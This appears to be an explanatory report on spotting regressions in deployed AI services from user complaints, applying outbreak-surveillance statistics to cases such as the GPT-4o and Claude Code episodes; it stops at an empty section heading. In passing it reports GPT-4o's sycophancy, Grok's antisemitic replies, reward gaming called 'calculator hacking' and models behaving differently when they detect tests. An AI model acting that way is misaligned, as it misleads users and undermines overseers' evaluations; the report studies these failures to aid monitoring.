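# Early warning of AI model regressions from user reports: methods and evidence from outbreak surveillance

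## Model updates, user reports and outbreak surveillance

Companies that run AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude keep changing them after release, mostly to improve the service or cut its cost. Sometimes the model's behaviour gets worse afterwards. It may lose track of a task, write poorer code, or flatter people who need a straight answer. A regression is a decline in behaviour that follows an update to a model, its instructions or its serving system. Users often notice a regression before the company does, and some of them complain through a thumbs-down, a feedback form, a support ticket or a public post. A user report is any such complaint about a response.

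Health departments have worked on a similar problem for about 25 years. In a practice called syndromic surveillance, they monitor daily counts of vague complaints, such as fever or diarrhoea, for the first sign of an outbreak, and they have developed statistical methods to distinguish a real rise from normal daily variation. Whether these methods would also work on complaints about AI depends first on what goes wrong in an AI service and why the company's own tests don't catch all of it.

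### What can change after release

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make to a deployed AI service by layer. In the model itself, the provider can alter the weights (the numbers that training produces) through further training, or store them at lower precision to save computing power. The system layer around the model consists of the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the provider places ahead of every conversation; the classifiers that block unsafe content; the rules that route each request to a particular model or server; and the limit on how much computation each answer may use. A surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. A change at any layer can alter what users see while the model's public name stays the same. DeepSeek, for example, has offered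 deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has moved it through several versions under that name.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three separate changes in 2026, all made to the system around the model rather than to its weights. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its own earlier steps. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of responses.

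Hardware can cause regressions too. Anthropic runs the same models on three families of chips. In August and September 2025, a routing error, a misconfigured group of servers and a latent compiler bug degraded Claude's output over overlapping periods. The routing error alone affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

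It is hard to know from outside how often such things happen across the industry. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides the best count. It queried 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, compared the probabilities that each model assigned to its next word, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. However, the method detects any kind of change, and most changes may be harmless.

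### Why tests before release miss some regressions

Providers test their models before release, often at length. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why the usual tests are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in real use. Test suites cover too few of the things people do with a model. Testers choose difficult or provocative prompts, which don't represent ordinary traffic. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

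Test suites are also likely to miss rare misbehaviours. Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking, their name for one way of gaming the training reward, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses after the release of GPT-5.4. At that rate, a suite of 1,000 prompts would have about a 70% chance of producing no cases, even if the prompts were perfectly representative. A service that gives ten million answers a day would produce about 3,500 cases in that time.

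Their remedy is to take real conversations from the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. In the categories where they could compare this simulation with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, it predicted the direction of the shift 92% of the time for misbehaviours whose rate shifted by at least half. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. But the simulation estimated calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000, about one twenty-first of the true figure, mostly because the simulated setting did not match the real one closely enough.

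Other regressions go undetected because they occur only in an unusual combination of circumstances. Anthropic's caching bug appeared only when someone resumed a session after leaving it for an hour. It got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the company's own daily use of the product. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the length limit in the system prompt, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

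Some regressions will reach users whatever the provider does beforehand. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) conclude that individual complaints, pooled over time, should count as a form of evaluation in their own right. Their opening case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after about a week of complaints. Many similar bad experiences in a short time might be strong evidence about a system, even though a single one is weak evidence. Health departments already face the same statistical problem of deciding when a cluster of reports is strong evidence.

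### Syndromic surveillance

Traditional disease surveillance relies on diagnoses. A doctor suspects an infection, a laboratory confirms it, and someone reports the case to the health department. This can take days or weeks. Syndromic surveillance tracks what people with symptoms do before they have a diagnosis. They stay home from work, buy medicine, call a nurse hotline, or go to an emergency department, where a clerk records their chief complaint (the reason they give for coming).

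*Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the inspiration for the method to a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee. A parasite in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill, and investigators later discovered that sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew anything was wrong. England began a small pilot in 1999, using calls about colds and flu to a new telephone health line. Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, who helped to run the English system, recall in *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (2024) that the data came by fax once a week and staff typed them into a spreadsheet. Even so, calls rose before laboratory reports of influenza did.

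After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, fear of bioterrorism led American health departments to invest heavily in what had been experiments. *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003) reports that health departments had started systems at about 100 sites by May 2003. They hoped to gain hours or days of warning. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) notes that a one-day delay in treating people exposed to inhaled anthrax can lead to thousands more deaths.

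The systems have since become routine. In the United States, 85% of emergency departments send data to the national programme, often within 24 hours of a visit, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *About NSSP* page. The English service analyses more than 200,000 patient contacts a day. Its staff also use the data for reassurance. When an oil depot north of London burned in 2005, daily counts of breathing complaints helped to show that the smoke spreading over the region was not making large numbers of people ill.

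Health departments that track early symptoms get faster warnings but less specific ones. The early symptoms of inhaled anthrax look like any viral illness, so epidemiologists cannot identify the cause from a rise in the count alone. Buehler and colleagues compare two routes to a diagnosis. In the first, the count crosses a threshold, epidemiologists decide to investigate, and they take blood from several patients. In the second, a single patient falls ill unusually fast, goes to hospital and has a routine blood test. The laboratory needs up to 18 hours in both scenarios, so the statistical route is faster only if the alarm comes early enough. That route has the advantage when the nonspecific phase of an illness is long, but an alert doctor does better when the illness produces a distinctive sign. Something similar probably holds for AI. If a model starts printing garbled text, one good report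 is enough for an engineer. No single response can prove a slight loss of coding skill across many tasks, so a count of reports might help there.

*Biosurveillance*, a 2012 review, notes that clinicians and laboratory staff, not surveillance systems, diagnosed the first US cases of West Nile virus in 1999 and the anthrax cases of 2001. The anthrax outbreak, with 11 inhalational cases spread over a wide area, was too small to trigger a statistical alarm. Henning's *Overview of Syndromic Surveillance* says that syndromic surveillance does not replace physicians who report unusual cases. The article in Issues in Science and Technology raises a concern that applies well beyond medicine, that the gap between an outbreak just large enough to detect and one that everybody can see may be small.

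### From patients to users

The parts of an outbreak system have fairly direct counterparts in an AI service.

| Syndromic surveillance | AI service |
|---|---|
| Patient | User |
| Chief complaint | User report |
| Syndrome, such as fever with cough | Category of complaint, such as "forgets instructions" |
| Usual number of visits for that day | Baseline: reports expected that day if nothing has changed |
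| Outbreak | Regression |
| Health department | Provider |
| Laboratory confirmation | Engineers reproduce the fault |
| Treatment, or closing a contaminated source | Withdrawing or repairing the update |

The closest medical parallel to a model regression is a contaminated water supply, as in Milwaukee, because regressions do not spread from one user to another. Everyone connected to the source is at risk from the start, and the harm continues until someone shuts the source off. Early detection is therefore more useful than it is after a single release of anthrax, when all the victims have inhaled it before the first alarm.

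The comparison with outbreak surveillance is weakest on who gets counted. In *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses*, Aronis, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe the automatic collection of data on entire populations as a strength of syndromic surveillance over systems that rely on voluntary reports. Emergency departments create records in the course of treating patients. AI users gain little by filing a complaint, and most presumably just rephrase the question or give up. User reports are more like those in the American vaccine reporting system, which Dai and colleagues take as one of their models, because people choose whether to report suspected side effects.

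When reports are voluntary, a rising count is ambiguous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied public databases of AI incidents and found that raw counts mix how often each use causes harm, how much the systems are used, and how willing people are to report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws a parallel with epidemiology because pathogens and AI systems both encounter populations of unknown size. A provider has an advantage because it can count its own users and conversations, but it cannot look up how willing those users are to report problems in a given week.

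The other large difference favours the provider, which knows when it changed the system prompt and can check whether complaints rose from that day on. A health department does not know the date of an attack in advance. The provider can also use a staged release, which epidemiologists cannot do with an outbreak. A random share of users gets the update first while the rest keep the old version, so a difference in complaints between the two groups has few explanations other than the update.

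This advantage has limits. A latent hardware or compiler fault may surface on a date that isn't in any release notes. Changes can also overlap. Anthropic's three changes in the spring of 2026 each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The change log also helps only people who have access to it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found that none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one described in its safety documents. A regulator or customer monitoring a service from outside would be in roughly the same position as the health department, with many complaints but no date of a change to compare them against.

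### How to judge a detector

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests asking whether a deployed model's behaviour has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good. A detector for this purpose monitors a series of numbers and raises an alarm when they move too far from the baseline. It should raise few false alarms and detect real changes quickly.

Suppose a provider tracks one category of user report for 1,000 days, during which ten regressions occur. The detector raises 15 alarms. Five occur during regressions, at 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 days after the regression began, and the other ten are false alarms.

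| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | An alarm when no real change has occurred | 10 of them |
| Average run length | Mean time between false alarms when nothing has changed | About 100 days |
| Sensitivity | Share of real events that the detector flags | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that turn out to be real | 5 of 15, or 33% |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a real change to the first alarm | 3 days on average |

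These figures are close to what a good outbreak detector achieves. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added artificial outbreaks to real emergency-department counts from the Seattle area. They set six detectors to alarm once every 100 days on average, and the best detector found 54% of the outbreaks.

Each measure can mislead if read alone. The average delay leaves out the five regressions that the detector missed. Sensitivity includes some chance detections. An alarm that went off at random on one day in a hundred would catch almost 10% of regressions that lasted ten days. Positive predictive value depends on how common regressions are, as well as on the detector. With two regressions in the 1,000 days instead of ten, the same detector would raise about one real alarm and ten false ones, and its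 positive predictive value would fall from 33% to 9%.

Studies also use terms differently. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, use "sensitivity" for the share of outbreak days with an alarm and "power of detection" for the share of outbreaks caught at least once. Jackson and colleagues avoid the term "false-positive rate". Their historical data must have contained real outbreaks that nobody had labelled, so some apparently false alarms may have been true. A provider's past complaint data will have the same flaw, because the baseline will include regressions that no one identified.

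A provider can raise the threshold to get a longer average run length, but it will then miss more regressions and detect others later. It can also wait for a week of data before judging, which makes the count steadier but delays detection by up to a week. The need for one or the other grows with the number of series. If each of about 3,000 American counties ran a single detector that gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, the country would have three false alarms a day, according to the article in Issues in Science and Technology. English health officials analyse more than 12,000 series daily. An AI provider that split its user reports by model, product, language and type of complaint would soon have thousands as well.

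Can methods built for outbreaks detect harmful changes in an AI service's model from what users choose to report? If so, how many days would detection take at a rate of false alarms that investigators could tolerate?

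## How recent regressions in deployed models were noticed

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published dates for regressions in their own products, which show how long it took to notice and repair them without a formal outbreak-style detector. The delay includes the time users take to complain, the time staff take to decide that the complaints reflect a real problem, and the time they then need to find the cause and fix it. A statistical detector would mainly shorten the second step, so its benefit depends on how much of the delay occurred there.

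### GPT-4o and Grok

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The whole episode lasted about five days, slightly less than the week of complaints that Dai and colleagues describe.

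Before launching the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which works like a small staged release, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update. The other evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI relied on for the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively.

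User ratings had also helped to cause the problem. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

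The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence for counting complaints than the speed of its detection suggests. A detector that tracked the share of thumbs-down ratings might have missed the problem, since people sometimes give flattering answers good ratings. OpenAI says its staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback that weekend, but doesn't say which of them was decisive. Written complaints and public posts presumably mattered more than the ratings.

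The fastest case was noticed without statistics because, as with garbled text, one example was enough. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X, where anyone could see its answers. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to the code around Grok restored old instructions that changed how it interpreted users' posts. It began to produce antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The Grok team noticed bad responses the next morning, and the company disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

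### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's infrastructure bugs took much longer to find. On August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A few users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

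A rough calculation shows why. Suppose, as a guess, that a misrouted request is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to produce a complaint. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, total complaints rise by about 7%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a busy week. If 16% are misrouted, as in the worst hour of this episode, complaints rise by 144%. With a factor smaller than ten, the early rise would be even harder to see.

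Two more bugs began affecting Claude on August 25 and 26. One was a faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or syntax errors into code. The other was in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's programs for those chips. It affected a fast, approximate routine that picks out the most likely next words as Claude writes. With certain settings, the routine returned wrong results and sometimes left out the most likely word. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a different symptom had accidentally hidden this bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

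On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change sent far more Sonnet 4 traffic to the wrong servers, and the misrouted share peaked on August 31. Negative reports also jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change because it had no clear way to match complaints with recent infrastructure changes.

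The change log was therefore little help at first. Even if staff had compared it with the complaints at once, they would have found the load-balancing change, which had only exposed more people to a routing error that was already 24 days old. That would still have been a good lead, since the change and the error both concerned where requests were sent.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. By then developers were sharing examples of poor output widely on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected the company of throttling the service or secretly replacing its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Engineers reversed the faulty TPU configuration on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4, although the routing fix did not reach every platform until September 18. They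 rolled back the compiler-related change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never reproduced the fault there.

In a September 9 update to its status-page report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said two bugs were resolved and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models and said it had identified the root causes.

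The complaints were confusing because users' experiences varied so much. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too. One programmer could therefore get bad responses repeatedly while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the results changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

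Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the search. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, highlights the company's admission that its engineers have limited access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. Each user report therefore gave the engineers an example they could examine, as well as adding to the daily count.

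### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The three changes that degraded Claude Code in the spring of 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Detecting them took only part of that time.

The longest regression began on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because the old setting sometimes made the program think for so long that it appeared frozen. Anthropic explained the decision in a notice inside the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Because the change had been announced, much of the 34 days probably went on deciding whether faster answers were worth the loss in quality. An alarm on the second day would not have settled that question, but it might have shown how many people minded. Anthropic began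 investigating reports in early March and says that at first it could not easily tell them from normal variation.

The second change, the caching bug of March 26, was hard to diagnose. Claude Code became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic thinks the same bug explains this, because it kept discarding text that the system would otherwise have stored to avoid processing it again. A provider that counted complaints about quality and usage limits separately would have seen two smaller rises instead of one large one.

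Two unrelated experiments initially kept staff from reproducing the bug. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed its reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. When Anthropic later gave its models the faulty code changes and the surrounding code to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

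Some users investigated the problem themselves. Rentier Digital's blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* reports that an AI director at the chip maker AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on April 2, eight days before the caching fix and three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation. Fortune reported that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and other users said that Anthropic's response to their complaints had left them feeling "gaslit".

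Public anger lagged behind the faults. When Fortune (2026) described the backlash on April 14, Anthropic had already reversed the first change and fixed the second, and had not yet made the third. A system that relied on news coverage would have raised its alarm between regressions.

The third change, the limit on response length, lasted only from April 16 to April 20. Anthropic was already investigating the earlier complaints, and its engineers found the 3% drop by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. Without that investigation, they might have taken much longer to find it. Anthropic still credits users with making the whole investigation possible, especially those who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

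InfoQ (2026) notes that Reddit users also complained that Claude Code was delegating parts of its work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Anthropic's account does not address this complaint. Users could see the delegation only in detailed logs. One commenter warned that it was riskier in automated work, because a person using the tool interactively will notice a drop in quality and correct it.

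### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Anthropic confirmed a change in both of its cases. In September 2026, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many users began saying it had become less intelligent. 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes claims that OpenAI was sending requests from Chinese-speaking users to weaker models. Users elsewhere complained more about failed connections. On September 15, OpenAI released a new version of its app, which some users said helped a little. The article mentions a shortage of computing power and deliberate limits as possible explanations, but cites no statement from OpenAI confirming either.

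An improvement after an app update is weak evidence that the complaints were right. People who expect a repair may notice good answers more, and the update may have fixed something else. The claim about weaker models is easier to check. 凤凰网 describes a web page that gives users three random challenges to put to the model and then analyses the answers they paste back. The test relies on language models being poor at choosing random numbers and each having its own recognisable habits. It could suggest that a different model is answering, but it would be less useful if OpenAI were still serving GPT-6 Astra with less computation for each answer.

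According to the same article, such complaints appear within days of almost every major release. If that is true, a detector that compared the first week after a launch with an ordinary week would raise an alarm nearly every time. Some alarms would reflect real faults in the new model, and others heavier use or disappointment after the first enthusiasm faded. A provider would do better to compare each launch with earlier launches, although it has far fewer of those than ordinary weeks.

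Users can also notice a real decline but misidentify its cause. After the Claude Code episode, The Decoder observed that supposed regressions in a model often turn out to be changes in the tools or infrastructure around it. This matters little at first to someone counting complaints, because "the model got dumber" may still be good evidence of a decline even when the model itself hasn't changed.

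### Where the time went

The table gives the time from each confirmed change to the first effective fix. For GPT-4o, that fix was the edit to the system prompt, since the full rollback finished about two days later.

| Regression | Change went live | Company saw a problem or began investigating | First fix | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: old instructions | July 7, 2025 | Next morning | July 8 | 16 hours |
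| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | April 27 | 3 days |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | Late August | September 2 | 8 days |
| Claude: compiler bug | August 25–26, 2025 | Late August | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 days |
| Claude: routing error | August 5, 2025 | Late August | September 4 | 30 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | April 16, 2026 | Investigation already open | April 20 | 4 days |
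| Claude Code: caching bug | March 26, 2026 | Investigation already open | April 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | Early March | April 7 | 34 days |

The number of users affected explains much of the difference. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The Claude routing error is a better test, because the fault stayed the same while its reach grew. For about three weeks it affected 0.8% of requests, and Anthropic did not investigate. Anthropic began investigating around the time the share jumped. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reach, because the other two bugs had appeared a few days before the jump and must have added complaints.

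A regression is also easier to notice when its symptom is uniform. GPT-4o flattered people in much the same way everywhere, so thousands of complaints described the same recognisable problem. Two of the Claude bugs started within about a day of each other, and Anthropic fixed the one that produced stray Thai characters before the compiler bug, which had no such distinctive symptom.

When causes overlap, a provider can't reliably test a diagnosis by checking whether complaints fall after the repair. Anthropic fixed two faults in Claude Code on April 7 and April 10 but introduced another on April 16, leaving less than a week to see a drop in total complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI had only one update to suspect and could restore an earlier version, so it could act before it understood why the model had changed.

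A faster alarm would have helped most with the routing error, where about three weeks passed between the first complaints and the investigation, but that error also produced the weakest signal. In the Claude Code episode, the investigation began within days of the first change, and most of the remaining time was spent reproducing the caching bug and reconsidering the new default.

These cases are not representative. Regressions that nobody traced have no postmortem, so the table leaves out the longest delays, including some regressions that may be ongoing. It also leaves out faults that engineers fixed within an hour and never mentioned. The companies published dates but not daily counts of user reports, so outsiders cannot test whether a detector would have raised an alarm in August 2025 before Anthropic's staff did.

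## Who reports a problem and what the count measures

Suppose Anthropic had published a daily count of complaints for August 2025. The jump on August 29 could have meant that more requests were going wrong, that more people were using Claude, or that people who had seen complaints on Reddit were now sending their own. A detector that uses only the total cannot distinguish between these explanations.

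### Four factors in one count

The number of user reports in a day depends on how much people use the service, how often it harms them, how likely a harmed user is to report, and how often people report when nothing has gone wrong. "Harm" here means any fault the provider would want to fix, from broken code to dangerous advice. Let N be the number of conversations in a day, h the share of them that involve a harm, p the chance that a harmed user reports it, and f the chance that a user reports a conversation without harm. The expected count is then:

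reports = N × [h × p + (1 − h) × f]

The table applies this formula to an invented service with a million conversations a day, changing one factor at a time.

| What changes | Conversations (N) | Rate of harm (h) | Harmed users who report (p) | Unharmed users who report (f) | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 299 |
| More use | 1.5 million | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 449 |
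| More harm | 1 million | 1.75% | 2% | 0.01% | 448 |
| Harmed users report more readily | 1 million | 1% | 3.5% | 0.01% | 449 |
| More reports without harm | 1 million | 1% | 2% | 0.025% | 448 |

Each change adds about 150 reports, but only the rise in harm is a regression. Harm must rise by 75% to raise the count by 50%, because a third of the original reports came from people who had suffered no harm.

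A provider can remove the effect of growing use by dividing the count by the number of conversations. It can estimate f by checking how many of a sample of reports describe a real fault. The rate of harm and the willingness to report are much harder to separate, because they enter the formula only as a product. To tell them apart, the provider has to count harms without relying on reports, for example by checking a random sample of all conversations.

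The right measure of use isn't obvious either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback often appears in the later turns of a chat. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that conversations in which programmers sounded unhappy lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Long conversations may annoy people, or annoyed people may keep going until they get what they want. If length contributes to the annoyance, a product change that made conversations longer could raise complaints per conversation without making any single response worse.

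### The report-to-incidence ratio

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) defines the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. In the unchanged service above, ρ is 299 divided by 10,000, or about 3%. This is higher than the 2% reporting rate among harmed users because the count also includes reports from users who were not harmed.

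Nobody can calculate ρ from reports alone, but Dai and colleagues show that comparing groups of users requires only a limit on how far one group's ratio can exceed the average.

Take a group of users, and compare its share of all reports with its share of all users. By Bayes' rule, the first share divided by the second equals the group's reporting rate divided by the overall reporting rate. Each reporting rate is a harm rate multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. Therefore:

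share of reports ÷ share of users = (group's ρ ÷ overall ρ) × relative risk

The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the overall rate. If the left-hand side is at least β and the group's ρ is at most b times the overall ρ, the relative risk is at least β ÷ b.

In Dai and colleagues' example, a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, as it might if it made up 20% of users but filed 35% of reports. If the group over-reports by at most 25%, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

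The same algebra applies to comparisons over time. If reports per conversation rise by 50% after an update and ρ rises by no more than 25%, harm has risen by at least 20%. If ρ could have risen by 50%, harm may not have risen at all. A staged release helps because users of the old and new versions see the same news and feedback button, so their ratios should move together. The ratios may still diverge if users can tell which version they have.

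Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the rate of harm itself, using separate assumptions about true and false reports. Suppose that unharmed members of a group report at the average rate for the whole population, and harmed members at twice that rate. If the group then files 1.5 times its expected share of reports, at least half of its members must have been harmed. The calculation subtracts the reports the group would have sent if no one had been harmed, then divides by the extra reporting that harm causes.

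Both bounds depend on the accuracy of the assumed limits, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a provider cannot determine these limits from reports alone. It would have to estimate them from past launches or by checking unreported conversations.

### How few users report

Nam and colleagues studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of a scientific research assistant rated fewer than 2% of the reports it wrote, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026).

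*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, all from users who had agreed to share their logs. These users clicked "dislike" 65 times. They also typed 199 complaints and 187 dismissive replies, rephrased a question 4,773 times and repeated one 10,337 times. For each dislike, there were about six complaints or dismissive replies and 159 repeated questions. A repeat is weaker evidence of failure than a complaint, since people sometimes ask again just to see a different answer.

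Even at a low rate of 65 dislikes per 40,000 sessions, a service with ten million sessions a day would receive about 16,000 dislikes daily. The larger problem is that the people who report are unusual. In YouTube data analysed in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 60% of users reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw, while about 4% reported more than one in 100. If AI users are similar, a small number of habitual reporters could shift the total by leaving for a competitor. Counting how many different people report each day, rather than how many reports they send, would reduce their influence.

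The design of the feedback form also affects how many people report problems. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) compared the feedback tools in 32 AI products. Common faults were tools that were hard to find, unclear wording, and little attention to what users would gain. A redesign that fixed these faults would probably cause a sudden rise in reports, which may be mistaken for a model regression. Providers should therefore record changes to the feedback form in the same log as changes to the model.

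People also give generous scores when asked directly. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared users' chat ratings with their answers in an interview about the same chat. Many gave a perfect 5, but the interview answers contained far more signs of a bad or mediocre experience than the ratings did.

A provider can get around low reporting by looking for frustration in the messages users already send. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message, and it found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the feedback buttons produced. It agreed with human readers on 75% of a checked sample. But when Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had liked a response, all of them were biased towards "yes", and the most accurate overall recognised only 61.5% of the responses users disliked.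 A provider that relied on such a judge would also have to keep it unchanged while updating the product.

### What raises the count when harm has not risen

Complaints can rise without a regression, most simply because more people are using the product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites over 800 million later that year. If users behaved as before and the product stayed as good, complaints would have risen by about 60% over those months.

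Publicity is harder to correct for. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate rose to more than double the official figure for doctor visits. One explanation was that alarming news about a severe flu season had prompted healthy people to search for symptoms.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues argued in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that news coverage could not fully explain the overestimates, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They noted that Google's search engine had also begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which may have led people to search more about flu. Both kinds of error could affect an AI provider's count of user reports. News about a faulty model may bring in complaints from people the fault never affected, and a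 new pop-up with the question "Was this response worse?" may produce more.

Publicity may also lead users to keep complaining after a problem is fixed. On April 24, 2026, four days after Anthropic fixed the last of three Claude Code problems, Fortune quoted a user who doubted that all three were resolved and said the tool had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. The user may have hit a fault that Anthropic had missed, or may have started to notice ordinary mistakes more. One complaint isn't enough to tell which, and a count of such complaints might not be either.

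News coverage usually follows a wave of complaints, so a rising count is easiest to trust in the first few days of a regression, before publicity can prompt more reports. This timing helps an early-warning system, but the count is much less reliable for judging how bad the regression became or whether it has ended.

New releases, which almost always seem to draw complaints, are an exception because publicity starts on the first day and some people look for the new model's weaknesses. Dai and colleagues note that during the GPT-4o episode, some users posted absurd or disturbing answers they had deliberately provoked. Such posts can reveal a real fault, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

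Some complaints may be coordinated. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with bad ratings. This would usually raise f, the formula's rate of reports without harm. A provider can make review bombing harder by accepting only reports attached to a real conversation and counting each account once a day. It should be more cautious about discarding reports just because they arrive together and use the same words, since a real regression can also produce that pattern, and people in an organised campaign may have a genuine grievance.

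### What privacy rules hide

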